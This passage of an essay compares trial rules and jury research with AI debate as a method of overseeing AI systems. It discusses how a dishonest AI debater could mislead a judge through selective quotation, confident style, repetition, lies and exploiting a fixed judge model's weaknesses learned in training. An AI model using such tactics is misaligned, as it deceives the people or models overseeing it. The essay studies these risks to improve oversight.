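Levit also gives an example of interruption in a real trial. Rachel Jeantel was a key prosecution witness against George Zimmerman, who had shot the teenager Trayvon Martin. According to research that Levit cites, the prosecutor interrupted Jeantel and repeated her words so often that it undermined her account. The jury acquitted Zimmerman, though we can't tell whether the interruptions affected the verdict. The Duke experiment could not have detected this kind of harm because it kept the evidence the same.

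### Evidence, repetition and half-quotations

Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence if its value is "substantially outweighed" by certain dangers. These include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, and "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence". If three witnesses have already said that a traffic light was red and nobody disputes it, a judge can refuse to hear seven more. But the rule doesn't ban repetition, because evidence is excluded only when the dangers substantially outweigh its value.

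Courts try to settle disputes over evidence where jurors can't hear them. If a witness says something improper before the judge can rule on it, the judge tells the jurors to ignore it. Such instructions are hard to follow. The Third Circuit's *Preliminary Instructions Before Opening Statements*, model instructions from a federal appeals court, tell jurors not even to guess how a witness might have answered a question the judge has disallowed.

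Written debate has an advantage here, because developers can delete a passage before the judge reads it, but they need a way to decide what to delete. A program can find a false quotation or a repeated sentence. It would have more trouble telling whether a debater is repeating a point to wear down the judge or because the opponent never answered it. Deciding whether a technical argument is misleading is harder still, and developers with a program that could do this reliably would have much less need for debate.

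Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses. Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A trial judge with no scientific training may have to decide whether it does. Rule 706 lets the court appoint its own expert, but AI debate is meant for questions on which developers may have no independent expert they can trust.

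Rule 106 might be easier to borrow. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the rest of it, or any related statement, that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. In the debate trials with hidden stories, debaters could mislead judges with accurate quotations. A similar rule for debate could let the opponent immediately add the surrounding sentences without counting them toward its word limit. The added text would need a length cap, or a debater might bury a damaging quotation under pages of harmless context.

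### Demeanor

American courts generally want jurors to watch how witnesses behave. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, another model instruction, says jurors may consider a witness's "manner while testifying", along with memory, bias, and whether other evidence contradicts the testimony. *Rule 611* of the Michigan Rules of Evidence goes further, requiring the court to control how witnesses appear so that whoever decides the facts "can see and assess their demeanor".

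Conley and colleagues write that courts let jurors give demeanor whatever significance they choose. They also mention a 1978 television report in which a criminal defendant received coaching on how to seem more credible. If jurors take a steady voice as a sign of honesty, a dishonest witness benefits from good coaching.

Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies deception, criticized an older Ninth Circuit instruction that told jurors they might be guided by a witness's appearance. His *Comments on Problems in the Current Federal Instructions to Juries* (2013) calls appearance "probably most misleading" and a source of stereotypes. The instruction quoted above no longer mentions appearance, but it still mentions manner.

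The Ninth Circuit's *Model Jury Instructions* also warn jurors about unconscious bias. The instructions committee strengthened this warning after the Supreme Court emphasized that jury instructions help protect against bias. The Duke team's warnings about speech style had no significant effect, but jurors may find it easier to accept that race is unrelated to honesty than that speech style is.

A written debate avoids much of this problem. The judge sees no face, hears no accent, and doesn't have to know which model wrote which side. Researchers have argued that prejudice against Jeantel's dialect damaged her credibility when she testified, and that her low speaking volume may also have contributed. An AI debater would have neither disadvantage. But its choice of words could still make it sound authoritative, and the judge can't use its voice to check whether that confidence is real.

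### The burden of proof and the cost of lying

Under the Third Circuit's jury instructions, the government must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and the defendant doesn't have to present any evidence. Most AI debates treat the sides equally, so a judge who is 51% sure of an answer should choose it.

The same persuasive tactic can therefore change the verdict in one setting and not in the other. If it lowers a judge's confidence in the right answer from 55% to 47%, the verdict in a debate changes, but jurors in a criminal trial where the right answer is "guilty" should acquit at either level. If it lowers confidence from 95% to 85%, the debate verdict stays the same, but some jurors might now have a reasonable doubt. Civil trials are more like debate in this respect because they usually require only that a claim be more likely than not.

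Developers could give one side the burden of proof. For example, they might require the judge to be 95% sure that a piece of code is safe before approving it. A debater would then find it harder to get unsafe code approved through style alone, but the judge would also reject more safe code. In training, honest debaters would lose more often when they defended safe code with complicated arguments. Prover-estimator debate makes a similar tradeoff, since it doesn't guarantee a reward for a true but unstable argument.

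Courtrooms and AI debate also deal with lies differently. Under Rule 603, witnesses must swear or affirm that they will testify truthfully, and the government can prosecute them for perjury if they lie. Lawyers take no such oath, but the Third Circuit tells jurors that what lawyers say isn't evidence. If a lawyer says that the car was blue, jurors should look for a witness, a document or an agreed fact that supports it.

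When an AI debater asserts a fact, it acts as its own witness. If its quotations are verified, the judge can treat them as evidence and everything around them as argument, which partly restores the courtroom's distinction between the two. In a debate about physics or computer code, there may be no document that settles the question, and the judge then has to assess the debater's claims without verified quotations.

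A witness who lies can also go to prison, while a debater can only lose reward, and only if the judge recognizes the lie. OpenAI's rules told judges that a debater caught lying should lose the whole debate. The Ninth Circuit's instruction is more lenient, letting jurors reject everything said by a witness who deliberately lied about something important, or believe the parts they think are true. This makes sense for a witness, who might lie about an affair and tell the truth about a robbery, but it would make less sense in debate, where the strict rule is meant to make even one lie too risky.

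### Who answers the questions

In court, lawyers question witnesses, and jurors mostly listen. Some judges let jurors submit written questions, which the judge reviews with the lawyers before asking them. The Third Circuit's commentary cites field studies in which such questions helped jurors understand the evidence, without the harms critics had feared. But in Khan and colleagues' AI debates, letting judges ask questions did not improve their accuracy. Jurors may benefit more because a trial is longer and they can't reread the testimony (the Third Circuit tells them not to expect a written transcript).

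In OpenAI's version of cross-examination, a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent. Trials have no exact counterpart, but Rule 615 rests on a similar idea. If one side asks, the court must normally keep witnesses out of the room while others testify, so that they can't adjust their stories to fit what they hear. Likewise, the earlier copy of a debater hasn't seen the later attack, so it can't adjust its meaning in response.

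A copy of the debater is more useful than a witness kept out of the courtroom, because the witness may have spent months preparing with a lawyer and remembers each earlier question. To show that a witness has changed their story, a lawyer has to find a record of what the witness said before.

### Does opposition correct a biased judge?

Trials and AI debate share the idea that hearing two opposed speakers is better than hearing one. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested whether this helps people who already lean towards a verdict. They gave some participants reason to expect guilt before presenting a case. Participants then heard the facts either from two people, one for each side, or from one person who presented both sides. The prior expectation had less influence when two people presented the case.

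Conley and colleagues cite this work among experiments that found similar results with very different groups of people. It also agrees with the COVID-19 debates, in which judges kept correct beliefs more often than in consultancy. The comparison isn't exact, because the single presenter in the 1972 experiment gave the facts for both sides, whereas a consultant argues for only one. Since both groups in the older experiment heard both sides, it is a stricter test of whether having opposed speakers helps.

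The test concerned prior expectations, not dominant delivery, since neither presenter tried to be more forceful than the other. Hearing two speakers may weaken a judge's initial leaning but still leave the judge vulnerable to whichever speaker sounds more authoritative.

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes a laboratory experiment on how lawyers gather evidence. The researchers controlled how much of the evidence favored each side. Participants who represented one client searched harder when their first findings were unfavorable. This helps a client with a weak case, but it can make the case look closer than it is. If most of the evidence favors one answer and each side presents its ten best points, the judge may see ten points against ten.

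An AI debate with equal word limits could create the same impression. The honest debater has to tell the judge that its opponent's points are unusual, and a judge who can't see the rest of the evidence may be unable to check that claim. This could make judges less accurate even if both debaters wrote in the same style.

People who argue for a side may also come to believe in it. *The Adversarial Bias*, a 2025 review of the psychology of American legal procedure, suggests that playing an adversarial role distorts how legal actors interpret the evidence and what they believe about their own case. A lawyer can then be sincere but wrong, so jurors who look for signs of sincerity learn little about who is right. Irving and Askell's reason for preferring transcripts is that human liars give themselves away, which wouldn't apply to a human debater who had come to believe their own case. We don't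 know whether language models change their beliefs in this way when they argue.

### What trial judges get wrong

Professional judges may also fall for tricks that fool students and online workers. For *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave Florida trial judges three short reasoning puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On average, the judges solved fewer than half of the puzzles.

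The judges also had trouble with a problem that looked more like their work. A barrel had broken loose and injured someone, and they had to estimate the chance that workers had secured it negligently. Workers secured one barrel in 1,000 negligently. A negligently secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time, and a safely secured one 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 of the 100 secured negligently would break loose, and so would 999 of the 99,900 secured safely. Only 90 of the 1,089 loose barrels, about 8%, would have been secured negligently. About two in five judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%.

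Nobody argued either side of the barrel problem, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would have done after a debate. An honest debater could have set out the calculation above, and a judge who followed it would probably have changed their answer. But a dishonest debater could still have argued easily and confidently from the 90% figure. Legal training evidently doesn't make people immune to that kind of argument, consistent with the Duke team's finding that law students also responded to style.

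Guthrie and colleagues think judges first decide intuitively and sometimes override their intuition with deliberate reasoning. They proposed several ways to encourage such reasoning, including more time for each decision, written reasons, training with feedback, and checklists that make a judge consider each relevant factor. Their experiment didn't test whether any of these worked.

Developers can test checklists more easily than courts can, because a court seldom learns for certain whether a verdict was right. Developers can run the same debates with and without a checklist, on questions with known answers, and count the correct verdicts. A useful checklist for a debate judge might ask which claims the opponent left unanswered and which ones the judge has personally checked. Elasky and colleagues found that debate didn't help the AI judges that checked less after hearing from a critic, so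 the second question looks especially worthwhile. Still, a judge can fill in a checklist after making up their mind, so developers would have to measure accuracy rather than assume that the written reasons produced the verdict.

### A verdict that trains the speakers

A trial verdict gives lawyers little information about what persuaded the jury. The Third Circuit tells jurors that they won't have to explain their decision, and Rule 606 generally prevents them from testifying about their deliberations if someone challenges the verdict. Lawyers learn from experience and can rehearse before mock juries, but each new trial has different jurors and a different case, and gives them only one more verdict to learn from.

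A model in training may receive thousands of verdicts from the same judge, which may be enough for it to exploit a weakness that no human lawyer would have found.

Lawyers try to get jurors who suit their case by asking the judge to remove those who seem biased and by rejecting a limited number without giving a reason. In AI debate, the judge usually stays the same and training adapts the debater to it. Suppose a trick works on one person in twelve. A prosecutor who relied on it would rarely persuade a whole jury, because all twelve have to agree. But if developers happen to choose a judge model with that weakness, the trick could work in every debate. Using several different judges would help, provided they don't all share the weakness.

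The main reason to be careful when applying courtroom findings to trained debaters is that a debater trained on verdicts would drop any habit that lost it votes and keep any that won them. The Duke team's advice was useful to lawyers because they might not realize that talking over a witness made them look unfair, but a trained debater wouldn't need it. Evidence that a habit backfires is therefore less relevant to AI debate than evidence that one works, even if the benefit is small.

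### Which courtroom findings carry over

Interruption can't occur when each debater writes in a fixed turn and the judge reads only completed turns. We therefore can't infer from the Duke interruption ratings how a judge would react to a written debater. The lawyer who won the clashes made a worse impression, but that isn't evidence that dominance is harmless in writing. A written debater can still crowd out the opponent's points, and the judge may not notice because nobody visibly talks over anyone.

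Parts of the research on powerful speech apply more directly, since a debater can write with or without hedges. But the Duke recordings also differed in features that a written debate would mostly remove. Hesitations such as "uh" and "well" made up about half of the extra features the team counted in the woman's powerless testimony, and more than a third in the man's. A language model wouldn't normally write "uh" unless someone asked it to. The effect of assured wording alone could therefore be much smaller than the gaps in the Duke ratings, but we can't tell from the experiment how much smaller.

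A debater can still use repetition and length in a written debate. The Duke team compared witnesses who gave the same evidence in long or short answers. It didn't test repeated or long arguments, so the evidence that these mislead a judge has to come from debates. Lawmakers treat needless repetition as a problem in Rule 403, but they group it with wasted time and don't state that repeating a claim makes jurors believe it.

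Spoken AI debate would bring back the problems that writing removes. The experiments by Khan, Kenton, Liu and their colleagues all used written speeches, so they don't show how a judge would react if one AI system talked over another. Developers who wanted spoken debates could mute each system during the other's turn. If they allowed interruptions, they would need to test one version of a debate in which the interrupted debater finishes its point later, as the Duke witness in effect always did, and another in which the judge never hears the point. Comparing each version with the same debate without interruptions would show how much of any loss in accuracy came from the interrupter's manner and how much from the missing argument.
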